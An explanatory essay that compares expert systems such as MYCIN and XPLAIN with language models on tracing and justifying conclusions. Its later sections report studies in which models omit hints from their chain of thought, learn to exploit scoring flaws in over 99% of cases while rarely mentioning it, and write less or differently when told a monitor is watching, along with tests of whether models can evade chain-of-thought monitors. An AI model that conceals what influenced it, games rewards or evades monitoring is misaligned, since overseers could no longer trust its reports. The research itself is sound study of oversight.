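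Another weakness of the generation tasks is that they test more than the concept. One prompt for Pareto optimality (a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing) asks for a three-by-three payoff matrix with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, and may also require every number to be different. A person who understands the concept could still get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory, yet misclassified only about 18% of the game theory examples. Each model had at most nine of these generation tasks, so the results for single models are rough. For psychological biases, psychologists labeled Reddit posts by majority vote, so some of the "errors" there may be cases on which informed people disagree.

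The study's test of incoherence is more useful for terminological explanation because it needs no outside standard. The researchers asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each concept, then showed each model its own examples in a separate query and asked whether they fitted the concept. The study doubles its error rates, so the rates given here are again halved. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, with 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 (2% against 6.5%) but did worse at editing examples, so a model can evidently become more consistent without using a concept more correctly.

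### Results from newer models

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether newer models recognise correct definitions. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping in similar words. They asked models whether each definition was correct, expecting them to accept the correct definitions and many of the false ones, but found nearly the reverse. The models accepted between 16% and 75% of the correct definitions and rejected between 63% and 96% of the false ones.

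GPT-5.2 with reasoning off was best at rejecting false definitions and worst at accepting true ones, mostly because it rejected nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient. The average of the two rates, false definitions rejected and true ones accepted, was about 56% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and 69% for Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for guessing. But the prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a slot for the definition but not for the term, so the models may have had to guess which term each definition was for. Some rejections were also arguable. In a sample of correct definitions that GPT-5.2 rejected with reasoning on, the researchers found its criticism accurate 62% of the time, though stricter than the standard required.

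In the most revealing cases, a model repaired a definition without mentioning it. The standard defines demand paging as moving pages from auxiliary storage to main storage only when they are needed. The researchers deleted "to main storage". Opus 4.6 accepted the shortened version, but its reasoning described pages moving into main memory. An expert might give a model a definition to check that they both use a term the same way. The model could accept the expert's wording and still work with a different definition.

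None of this compares a model's definition with its own later use. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure based on paired tests, which check a model's use of a concept against its own earlier use. *PotARCin* (2026) makes such a comparison with grid puzzles, where the solver has to infer a rule. The model's definition of the rule takes the form of a program, so a computer can apply it and see whether the model's other answers agree. These are the percentages of agreement on the established ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and on a second set, P-ARC:

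| Model | ARC-AGI-1, classifying | ARC-AGI-1, generating | P-ARC, classifying | P-ARC, generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 88 | 75 | 67 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 77 | 68 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 87 | 63 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 67 | 56 | 22 |

The classification rates make the models look more consistent than they are, because most of the candidates are wrong answers and two judgements can easily agree in rejecting them. Generation requires the whole grid to match exactly. The table includes cases in which the stated rule was wrong, and *PotARCin* cautions that such cases say little about whether a model can use a rule. They still matter to someone who wants an explanation, because a model that states one rule and follows another has misdescribed what it does, whether or not the stated rule was correct. On the P-ARC generation tasks, three of the four models departed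 from their own stated rule more often than they followed it. This is the closest of these tests to the requirement that PEA met by design, although a puzzle rule is not quite a term and newer models have since appeared.

### Asking a model to define a word it has just learned

A model can define an ordinary word well by repeating what dictionaries say. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ruled this out by teaching a model words that no dictionary contains. They added a new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and trained only that token's embedding, the list of numbers the model takes in for the token. The training examples used the new word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", followed by replies of a certain kind, such as a single sentence or a wrong answer. None of the examples described what the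 word meant.

They then asked the model to define the word. They checked each definition with a method they call plug-in evaluation, which puts the definition into the prompt in place of the word and measures whether it has the same effect. The score is (x − b) / (t − b), where b is the model's normal behaviour, t is the behaviour in the training examples and x is the behaviour with the word or its definition in the prompt. A score of 100% means that the prompt moves the model's behaviour all the way from b to t.

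| What the word asks for | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, except for the habit of saying "like". Single synonyms did much worse. The long definitions are only partly the model's own, because Gemma answered twelve questions about each word and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, in the case of "like", Gemini may have drawn on the style of Gemma's answers as well as their content.

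Equal scores also don't guarantee equal meanings. The definition of the wrong-answer word was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, and its score of 127% means the judge rated the results even more wrong than the training examples. Those examples presumably contained mistaken answers rather than gibberish. Plug-in evaluation can show that a definition moves the model's replies in the right direction, but a full check would also compare the replies produced by the word with those produced by the definition.

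In an earlier, informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that it had learned to answer with a single sentence. One synonym it gave was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap by the formula above. The word had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" is a fairly accurate report of how the model uses the new word, but a person who read it as a definition would not guess that the new word meant "brief".

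### Scoring labels for a network's internal features

Researchers face a similar problem when they find unnamed patterns of activity inside a network. A feature is a pattern that tends to occur with a particular kind of text. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the first network's activity into many such patterns. A language model then reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and proposes a label, such as "islands".

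To test the label, another model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. The label's score is either the correlation between predicted and actual activity or the proportion of passages the model sorts correctly. If the label were "water" but the feature responded only to islands, the predictions would be wrong for passages about rivers. This error would show up only if the test included such passages. On random text, "water" might score almost as well as "islands".

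A label can fit the passages that activate a feature and still misdescribe the feature's effect on the model's output. Researchers test the effect by strengthening the feature and checking whether the model's text turns to the subject in the label. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark whose concept descriptions come from feature labels, scores such text from 0 to 2. It found that even simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for five AxBench concepts, including islands, and the resulting text scored between 1.54 and 1.91, against 0.4 or less when the prompt left the concept out. The labels were therefore good enough as English descriptions for a model to learn from text written to match them, but this does not show that the original features mean the same thing.

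## Tracing how a conclusion was reached

MYCIN could report how it reached a conclusion because it kept a record of each consultation, which its builders called the history tree. Scott and colleagues print part of one. Each node was a goal, and MYCIN recorded there whether it had asked the physician or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and which clause stopped each rule that failed. When a rule's clauses created a new goal, MYCIN placed it one level down.

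The top goal in the printed fragment is to identify an organism. Rule 3 requires the organism's category, so finding the category becomes a goal on the next level. Rule 37 can help settle the category, but it depends on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule concludes anything about that, so MYCIN prompts the physician for the answer. This prompt is question 15 of the consultation, and the tree connects it to the organism's identity through the two rules.

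### Climbing and descending the chain of goals

The WHY and HOW commands move through this tree in opposite directions. According to Clancey, MYCIN interprets WHY as asking which rule the current goal appears in and what goal that rule draws a conclusion about. The reply is therefore one level up the tree, and a second WHY goes up another level. HOW goes down, from something MYCIN has established to the rules or answers that established it.

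*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) includes an exchange about a patient named Mary. MYCIN's question 42 is whether Mary lives in a crowded environment, and the physician wants to know what this has to do with her illness.

1. The physician types WHY. MYCIN finds the rule that needs the answer, rule 533, and prints its goal, which is to determine what organisms might be causing the infection, other than any seen on cultures or smears.
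2. MYCIN divides the rule's conditions into those it has settled and those it has not. It has established that the infection is meningitis, that the stain of the spinal fluid culture showed no organisms, and that the infection is bacterial. Only the crowded environment remains. If Mary does live in one, there is weak evidence (0.2) for *Neisseria meningitidis*.
3. The physician types WHY again. The goal is now the organisms, so MYCIN goes up to rule 92, one of the rules that direct the consultation as a whole. MYCIN wants to know the organisms in order to choose a treatment, or to decide that Mary needs none.

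At this point the physician could go back down by typing HOW with the number of a clause, for instance to see how MYCIN had concluded that the infection was bacterial. Scott and colleagues print two such requests from another consultation. When the physician asks how MYCIN established an organism's need for oxygen, it cites rule 27 and the certainty factors that rule produced. When the physician asks how it obtained the result of the gram stain, a laboratory test that sorts bacteria into two groups, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. Every series of HOW requests eventually reaches a fact like this one, which came from outside the program.

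*Knowledge-Level Explanation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes the same two commands for a program that diagnoses household wiring. The program asks whether a switch is up. If the user types "why" five times, the answers trace the question back through three stretches of live wiring to the light, and then tell him that this is what he asked about. The textbook explains that users need both commands because they may accept the goal behind a question but doubt another condition that the program treats as settled. Mary's physician might agree that crowding is relevant to bacterial meningitis and still doubt that the meningitis is bacterial. The physician can use WHY to see that assumption and HOW to check it.

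MYCIN could not explain why crowding matters, or why it had concluded that the patient had meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, because its rules did not include those reasons.

### Complete, causal and readable

A trace that explains a conclusion must meet three separate requirements. It must be complete, recording every step whose removal would have changed the conclusion. It must be causal, meaning that the recorded steps are the ones that produced the conclusion. And a person must be able to read it.

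MYCIN's traces were complete at the level of rules because the history tree included rules that failed as well as those that succeeded. They were causal because the inference engine recorded the rules as it applied them, and each conclusion became data for later rules. Scott and colleagues point out that, besides this record, the explanation program needs information about when the engine tries a rule and what makes a rule fail. MYCIN's programmers wrote that information directly into the explanation routines, which did not read the engine's code. If someone had changed the engine without updating the routines, MYCIN could have given false explanations even when its record was accurate.

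Small errors in a trace can mislead. The tree in Scott and colleagues' paper shows rule 9 failing on its first clause, which requires a gram-negative stain. But in the accompanying dialogue the stain is gram-negative and the organism is a rod, so the rule should have failed on its second clause, which requires a coccus (a round bacterium). The error is probably in the drawing rather than in MYCIN, but a physician who trusted the tree would recheck the wrong laboratory result.

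MYCIN's builders made its traces readable by composing every rule from a set of about 60 standard parts, each with a template for turning it into English. The traces were also easier to read because each rule corresponded roughly to one step a physician might take. According to the wiring textbook, its explanations show only the rules, so the user doesn't need to know anything about the underlying computation.

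The old Digitalis Therapy Advisor had no such luck with its procedures. Swartout prints its account of checking a patient's thyroid function, which matters because an underactive thyroid makes people more sensitive to digitalis. The program reports that it asked about myxedema, a severe form of the condition, and that the user said it was present. It then reports four operations:

- It added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions".
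- It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions", and it lists the four that remained.
- It set the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67, which was "previously undetermined".
- It added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

All of this matches what the program did, but Swartout calls three of the four operations "somewhat mystifying". They are bookkeeping that lets the program look up later why it reduced the dose, and a physician would do the equivalent without thinking. Only the third operation bears directly on the dose, and even that line just implies that the program is about to lower it. A physician would have learned more from the sentence "I am reducing the dose because the patient has myxedema."

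To produce that sentence, the program would have to distinguish the operations that were medical reasoning from those that were record keeping, and nothing in the code marked the difference. So a faithful trace can be unhelpful because it includes too much, and shortening it requires a judgement about which steps mattered.

### A log of every multiplication

A language model could have a complete and causal trace too, if its developers recorded every arithmetic operation the network performs. A model with 100 billion weights that uses each weight about once per token performs roughly 100 billion multiplications per token, or about 30 trillion for a 300-token answer. Someone who read one multiplication per second would need almost a million years to read the log.

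The main difficulty, more than speed, is that no line in the log is about steroids or bacteria. Each line records only that one number times another gave a third, and none is obviously dispensable. The Advisor's trace, by contrast, contained one useful line among the bookkeeping, and a reader who knew some pharmacology could pick it out. An engineer could use the log to reproduce the run exactly, or to change an input and see what happens, but a physician could do much the same by asking the model the question again. The log has almost no value as an explanation until someone finds larger units in it that mean something.

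Researchers can look for a shorter account in the model's chain of thought, which is already in English, or in the network's internal activity, which they can try to summarise.

### Is a chain of thought a trace?

A chain of thought is readable, and because it can affect the answer, it is more like a person's working on paper than an explanation given afterwards. But MYCIN's engine could not apply a rule without recording it, whereas a language model can be influenced by something in its input without mentioning it, and can write steps that have no effect on the answer.

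Researchers can test for useless steps by altering the written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. On some tasks the answer rarely changed, so most of the written reasoning can't have produced it. On others it often changed, which shows that the text influenced the answer but not that it contained everything that mattered.

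The hint experiments look for such omissions. In the first well-known version, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a particular answer. The hint was either a suggestion from the user or a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Across 13 tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

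One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model explained that Rooney plays soccer and that the phrase refers to the 18-yard box. With the bias, it called the sentence implausible because the "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or to golf. The position of the correct answers in the examples had changed the model's answer, but the explanation doesn't mention this. The reasoning is coherent, and a reader who didn't know the rules of soccer might accept it.

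GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 were not reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) repeated the test on two reasoning models. They asked each question with and without a hint and kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. They then measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint, adjusting for answers that would have switched by chance.

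The study used six kinds of hint. Three were fairly harmless: a professor's opinion, an answer the model appeared to have given earlier, and a visual mark beside the correct options in a set of examples. A user would particularly want to know about the other three: an answer hidden in the question's metadata, an answer visible in the code that would grade the response, and an answer described in the prompt as coming from unauthorised access to a system.

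| How often the reasoning disclosed the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 25% | 39% |
| The three more troubling kinds | 20% | 29% |
| Unauthorised access only | 41% | 19% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when the model concealed the hint and 1,440 when it disclosed it, so the hint was not left out to save space. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, and in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

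This design is strong because it establishes the cause independently of the text. If adding a hint changes the answer, the hint influenced it, and a trace that omits the hint is incomplete. Such a trace lacks a line like MYCIN's "You said so." The percentages deserve less weight because they come from multiple-choice tests on two models from early 2025, and other hints would give other rates. A chain of thought that omits the hint might also contain sound reasoning that the model would have accepted anyway once the hint had drawn its attention to the option. Even then, a user asking how the model reached its answer would want to know about the hint.

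### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

When a model's text may be incomplete, researchers have to examine the network itself to see what the model does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this for a range of short prompts in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a one-word answer to 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens.

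The researchers found two pathways working in parallel, and no sign of the method taught in schools. One pathway estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, with what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results single out 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The model's explanation is therefore a reconstructed explanation. It is a good argument that the answer is right, and it would help a child who was learning to add, but as a trace it is false. There is no mystery about where it came from, since people explain addition this way in countless texts. The pathways, by contrast, developed during training because they gave correct sums, and the model never had to describe them. (How well models can report on their own workings in general is a separate question, which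 a later section takes up.)

The addition example concerns an explanation given after the answer, but the same paper also compares the steps a model writes while working out an answer with its internal pathways. Asked to round down five times the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out the correct steps, and the pathways matched them. The researchers then asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. (The cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3.) The written steps go from the cosine to the answer, but internally the model had taken the user's 4 and divided it by 5 to find the cosine it needed.

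This is a hint experiment in which the model's internal computation is also visible. It also shows why checking each line of a chain of thought is a poor way to test whether the chain is a trace. Two of the three statements in the model's working are correct arithmetic, and the false one looks like an ordinary mistake.

### How researchers trace a pathway, and what they miss

Researchers can't read pathways directly from the weights, because individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues used a method called circuit tracing, which works roughly as follows.

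1. They train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that do most of the processing within each layer. It has to produce the same outputs from a small number of active features, much like those that a sparse autoencoder finds. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it had 30 million features to choose from.
2. They run a prompt and note which features are active. For each pair, they calculate how much the earlier feature contributed to the later one.
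3. This gives a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the next token. They discard the features that contributed little, and group similar ones under a label such as "ends in 5".
4. They test the graph on the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group of features, to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Without the last step, the explanation could be plausible but wrong, because the pathways could belong to the imitation and not to the model. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in other text, where the model had to work out the year of a journal's 36th volume and no sum appeared on the page. This suggests that the features perform addition and do not just respond to how the question looked.

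The graph still leaves out a great deal. Because the imitation is imperfect, the graph contains error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. Models also use a mechanism called attention to select which earlier words to draw information from. The method takes those selections as given, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why that word was selected. If the interesting part of a computation lies in that selection, the graph will miss it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

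The labels depend on human judgement, and understanding the graph for even a short prompt can take hours. Each graph also covers only one token, so a 2,000-token chain of thought would need 2,000 graphs, and someone would have to work out how they fit together. Circuit tracing can therefore catch a false trace in a small case, as it did with the addition, but it can't yet provide a full trace for the kind of answer a physician or lawyer would want explained.

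### When the model needs the written steps

A serious objection to the hint experiments is that they make the chain of thought unnecessary. A model given the answer in the prompt doesn't need to reason its way there, so it's unsurprising that its written reasoning is a poor guide to what happened. On a task the model can't do without writing out intermediate steps, it needs the chain of thought to reach the answer.

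A language model usually passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it has to write something. If a problem needs more sequential steps than that, the model must write intermediate results into the text and read them back, using the chain of thought as memory. The trace is then causal, in the sense that deleting an intermediate result would spoil the answer.

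METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which two Gemini models had to solve hard science questions while making their reasoning appear to be about a different subject. The models could not fool a monitor without losing a good deal of accuracy. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are typically more informative to a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) concludes that reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave is imperfect and may not stay possible, but is useful enough that developers should try to preserve it.

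A monitor, however, needs less from the text than a person who asks for a trace, because one incriminating sentence is enough to raise an alarm, even if the rest of the reasoning is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates "process" questions, about what steps a model took (such as whether it applied a certain theorem), from "influence" questions, about why it gave one answer and not another. The hint experiments were about influence, while the experiment with the Gemini models was about process.

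The reply is much stronger for process. Suppose a model has to calculate a drug dose in twelve stages, and the user has mentioned preferring a low dose. The model may need to write down all twelve stages, but it doesn't need to write that the user's preference made it choose the more cautious of two formulas, because that choice takes no long calculation. Its chain of thought could record the arithmetic accurately and still leave out what decided the result. This may also be why Chen and colleagues found lower disclosure rates on their harder questions, where a hint saves more work, although that finding at first seems to count against the reply.

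The same paper also replaces the distinction between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with several levels of necessity. Some such scale seems unavoidable, since whether reasoning is necessary always depends on the model, just as a child needs paper to multiply 36 by 59 but some adults don't.

### Models that need to write less

By late 2026, models could do considerably more work without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes. The study measured how well models reason without a chain of thought, and their controllability, which is how far they can shape their written reasoning when told to.

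Silent reasoning improved with lower perplexity in the base model, the network as it stands before further training on instructions and graded answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ),

so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers have always tried to lower this number, because it is what the first stage of training optimises. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. One plausible reason is that a good prediction often requires working something out on the spot, as when a textbook prints a result without the derivation. But a correlation across successive models can't show this by itself, since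 newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once.

Some changes in architecture had the same effect. The post on perplexity cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before producing a token. That would weaken the argument that relies on a fixed number of layers, because the model could take more steps in a row without writing anything.

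Controllability had different causes: it could increase with reinforcement learning, which is training on graded attempts, and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but concludes that monitoring through the chain of thought will become harder as models grow more capable. The Russian business magazine Инк adds in its summary of the study that models with more control over their reasoning were not better at evading monitors in separate tests, and that the ability to alter a chain of thought does not prove an intention to deceive. The magazine also mentions earlier OpenAI work in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote less. Developers could therefore choose the smaller model in some cases because its reasoning is easier to read, although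 this takes more computing power.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a technical paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these results for general readers.

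*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports on tests in which AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. AISI rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested managed about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and cover only mathematics, but the increase changes what a reader can infer from a chain of thought. When an earlier model solved a 20-minute problem correctly, that was good evidence that its written steps had helped it reach the answer. GPT-6 Astra might have solved the same problem without writing any steps, so the steps it does write could be an explanation of an answer it already had.

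AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test covered only explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use. Some evidence suggests that an audience can affect the text even without such an instruction. In one case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. MYCIN, by contrast, built the same history tree whether or not the physician typed WHY.

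## Justifying a conclusion by general principles

MYCIN could apply the tetracycline rule that had puzzled Clancey to any patient whose age it knew, but it could not justify the rule. Clancey's 1983 analysis, which sets the age limit at eight rather than seven, gives a causal reason and a social one. The causal reason is that tetracycline binds to metals such as calcium (chelation) and settles in developing bones and teeth. The social reason is that the child's permanent teeth come through blackened, and people mind having black teeth.

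The rule's author didn't need to include any of this. Chelation works the same way in every child, so a program that worked through the chemistry each time would reach the same decision more slowly. Physicians also apply rules without working through the reasons for them. Clancey found that they very often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had gone through.

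Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, points out that an expert can break a rule in a difficult case by thinking about its justification. Suppose a six-year-old has a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline will treat. A doctor who knows that the age limit is meant to protect teeth will prescribe the drug, but a program that has only the rule will not. The justification also explains why there is an age limit at all, and suggests that the risk changes little at exactly age eight.

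### Where a justification can stop

Clancey expands the rule by putting three steps between its condition and its conclusion. Tetracycline in a young child leads to chelation in growing bones, then to discoloured teeth, which are an undesirable change in the body, so the doctor should not give the drug. Clancey could have used thirty steps, since someone could still ask why discoloured teeth are undesirable, or which molecules take part in the chelation and under what conditions. Answering the question about molecules would soon involve the theory of chemical bonding.

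He answers that where an explanation should stop depends on the reader. An explanation satisfies people when it connects to a pattern they already know. Most readers are content to learn that tetracycline discolours teeth, because they know that doctors avoid drugs with harmful effects.

But a satisfied reader can still be wrong, as another of Clancey's examples shows. Medical students learned to picture bacteria eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this account, although it still works as a memory aid. It ends at a familiar idea and feels like a reason. Familiarity can guide how much detail to give, but it isn't evidence that the steps are true. If a reader doubts a step, someone has to examine that step in more detail, even if everyone else accepts it.

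General principles sometimes explain a rule better than more detail does. One MYCIN rule is that if a patient's white blood cell count is below 2.5, E. coli and two other bacteria might be causing an infection. Clancey explains it by moving to more general ideas and back again. A low count is a form of immunosuppression, so the patient is a compromised host. Compromised hosts get infections from bacteria that normally live in the body, including the three in the rule. The explanation contains no molecular detail. It works because the same pattern covers rule 543, about steroids, and any other rule in which a patient's defences are weakened.

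### Four bases for a rule, four sources of knowledge

Clancey found that MYCIN's rules rested on four different bases, and only one of them calls for a causal argument.

- **Identification:** the rule uses the properties of a class to recognise a member. If an organism is a gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen, it may belong to the genus *Bacteroides*.
- **Cause:** one thing in the rule brings about the other, as steroids leave a patient open to infection.
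- **World fact:** the rule relies on common knowledge. A male patient is not pregnant, and a young man may be a military recruit living in crowded quarters, where disease spreads easily.
- **Domain fact:** the rule follows from a definition in the field. If a patient swallowed a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the patient has not had an adequate dose, because "adequate" means that enough of the drug is present in the body.

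For identification, world facts and domain facts, Clancey thinks it is enough to state the property, fact or definition. Causal rules need more justification, and how much is available depends on what doctors know. They may know only that two things occur together, know which causes the other but not the details, or understand the whole process. Most of MYCIN's causal rules were of the second kind, so an honest justification of them would have had to include the fact that the details were unknown.

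Chandrasekaran asks instead how the knowledge got into the system. He lists four sources, and each permits a different justification. Applied to the tetracycline rule, they would look like this:

| Source of the rule | Justification it permits | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone told the builder | A pharmacology textbook forbids the drug for young children | The book is mistaken or out of date |
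| Generalising from examples | Many young children who took the drug had stained teeth | Those children were unusual in some other way |
| Explanatory inference | The drug would explain the stains that dentists have seen | Something else would explain them equally well |
| Deeper understanding of the field | The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and discolours them | A link in the causal chain is false |

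Diagnostic rules usually come from explanatory inference. A rule may list a certain organism as a possible cause whenever a patient has certain symptoms, because the organism would explain them. Chandrasekaran notes that a system can solve problems with such a rule even if it can't make the inference itself. To justify the rule, the system needs access to the history of the inference, which might include how doctors came to recognise those symptoms as a distinct disease.

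The basis for a rule can differ from the source someone learned it from. The tetracycline rule is causal, but a programmer who copied it from a textbook knows it only on authority and can only cite the book. The citation mostly leaves open what justifies the rule, since whoever wrote the book must have relied on examples, an inference or an understanding of the chemistry. But it does tell the user where to look.

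### What a principle commits a system to

"This patient is six" is a reason to withhold tetracycline, but it applies to one patient and belongs in a trace. The principle "avoid drugs that settle in growing bones and teeth" also covers other patients and drugs, so people can check it against cases nobody considered when writing it. For example, it implies that tetracycline could harm an unborn child, and doctors do avoid the drug in pregnancy. If a program gave this principle as its reason and then prescribed tetracycline to a pregnant woman, the user would have found either a mistake in the program or an exception missing from the principle.

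A principle can also be too general to check. Clancey observes that most of MYCIN's rules against giving an antibiotic refer to an undesirable change in the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. The principle "avoid drugs that cause undesirable changes" would connect these rules, but nearly every drug has side effects. No prescription could be evidence for or against the principle until someone specifies how to weigh harm against benefit.

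The same loss of precision occurs in Clancey's most complicated example, a rule that uses the protein level in spinal fluid to tell four types of meningitis apart. The rule has five ranges of protein, each with its own list of certainty factors. An expert summarised it for him at three levels:

1. Below 40, think of a viral infection. Above 100, think of a bacterial or fungal infection or tuberculosis.
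2. Low protein suggests an acute process, and high protein suggests a severe or long-term one.
3. An infection in the meninges, the membranes around the brain, stimulates the production of protein.

Bacterial meningitis shows why the wording of the second summary matters. The disease is acute, so a student taught that "low protein suggests an acute process" would expect low protein. But protein is usually high, and the expert's summary fits only because it also includes severity. The third summary is the easiest to remember, but it doesn't help distinguish the four types.

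Clancey wrote a program that justified MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient a compromised host. The reader had to work out the remaining steps, including how the bacteria get from the lungs to the brain.

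He decided against making MYCIN reason through these steps, because doctors usually can't confirm them one by one. They often work out how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it, and then use the causal story to check that everything fits. A justification can therefore come after the conclusion and still support it, as long as the check can fail. The causal story adds no support if the doctor would have found one for any diagnosis.

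### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

Swartout's XPLAIN kept the reasons for its rules because its automatic programmer, called the writer, needed them to produce a digitalis program. The writer drew on a domain model and a set of domain principles.

The domain model contained causal facts. High calcium in the blood, low potassium, and more digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

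The domain principles described how to do things. The one that Swartout prints has three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate drug toxicity.
- **Domain rationale:** some finding causes a dangerous change in the patient, and a higher level of the drug causes the same change.
- **Prototype method:** if the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise maintain it.

This principle is common sense about drugs in general. It has blanks for the drug, the finding and the danger instead of mentioning digitalis or calcium. The writer turned it into a program as follows.

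1. It started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into more specific goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity.
2. It took the principle with that goal and compared the rationale with the domain model. High calcium fitted the blank for the finding, because both calcium and digitalis could lead to fibrillation. Low potassium fitted too.
3. It copied the method once for each match and filled in the blanks. One copy became an instruction to reduce the dose of digitalis if calcium was high and otherwise to maintain it.
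4. It treated the parts of each copy as new goals, such as finding out whether calcium was high. It also had to settle what to do for a patient with both problems. The answer was to reduce the dose twice, so it fed the result of one check into the other.
5. It carried on until every remaining step was an operation built into the system.

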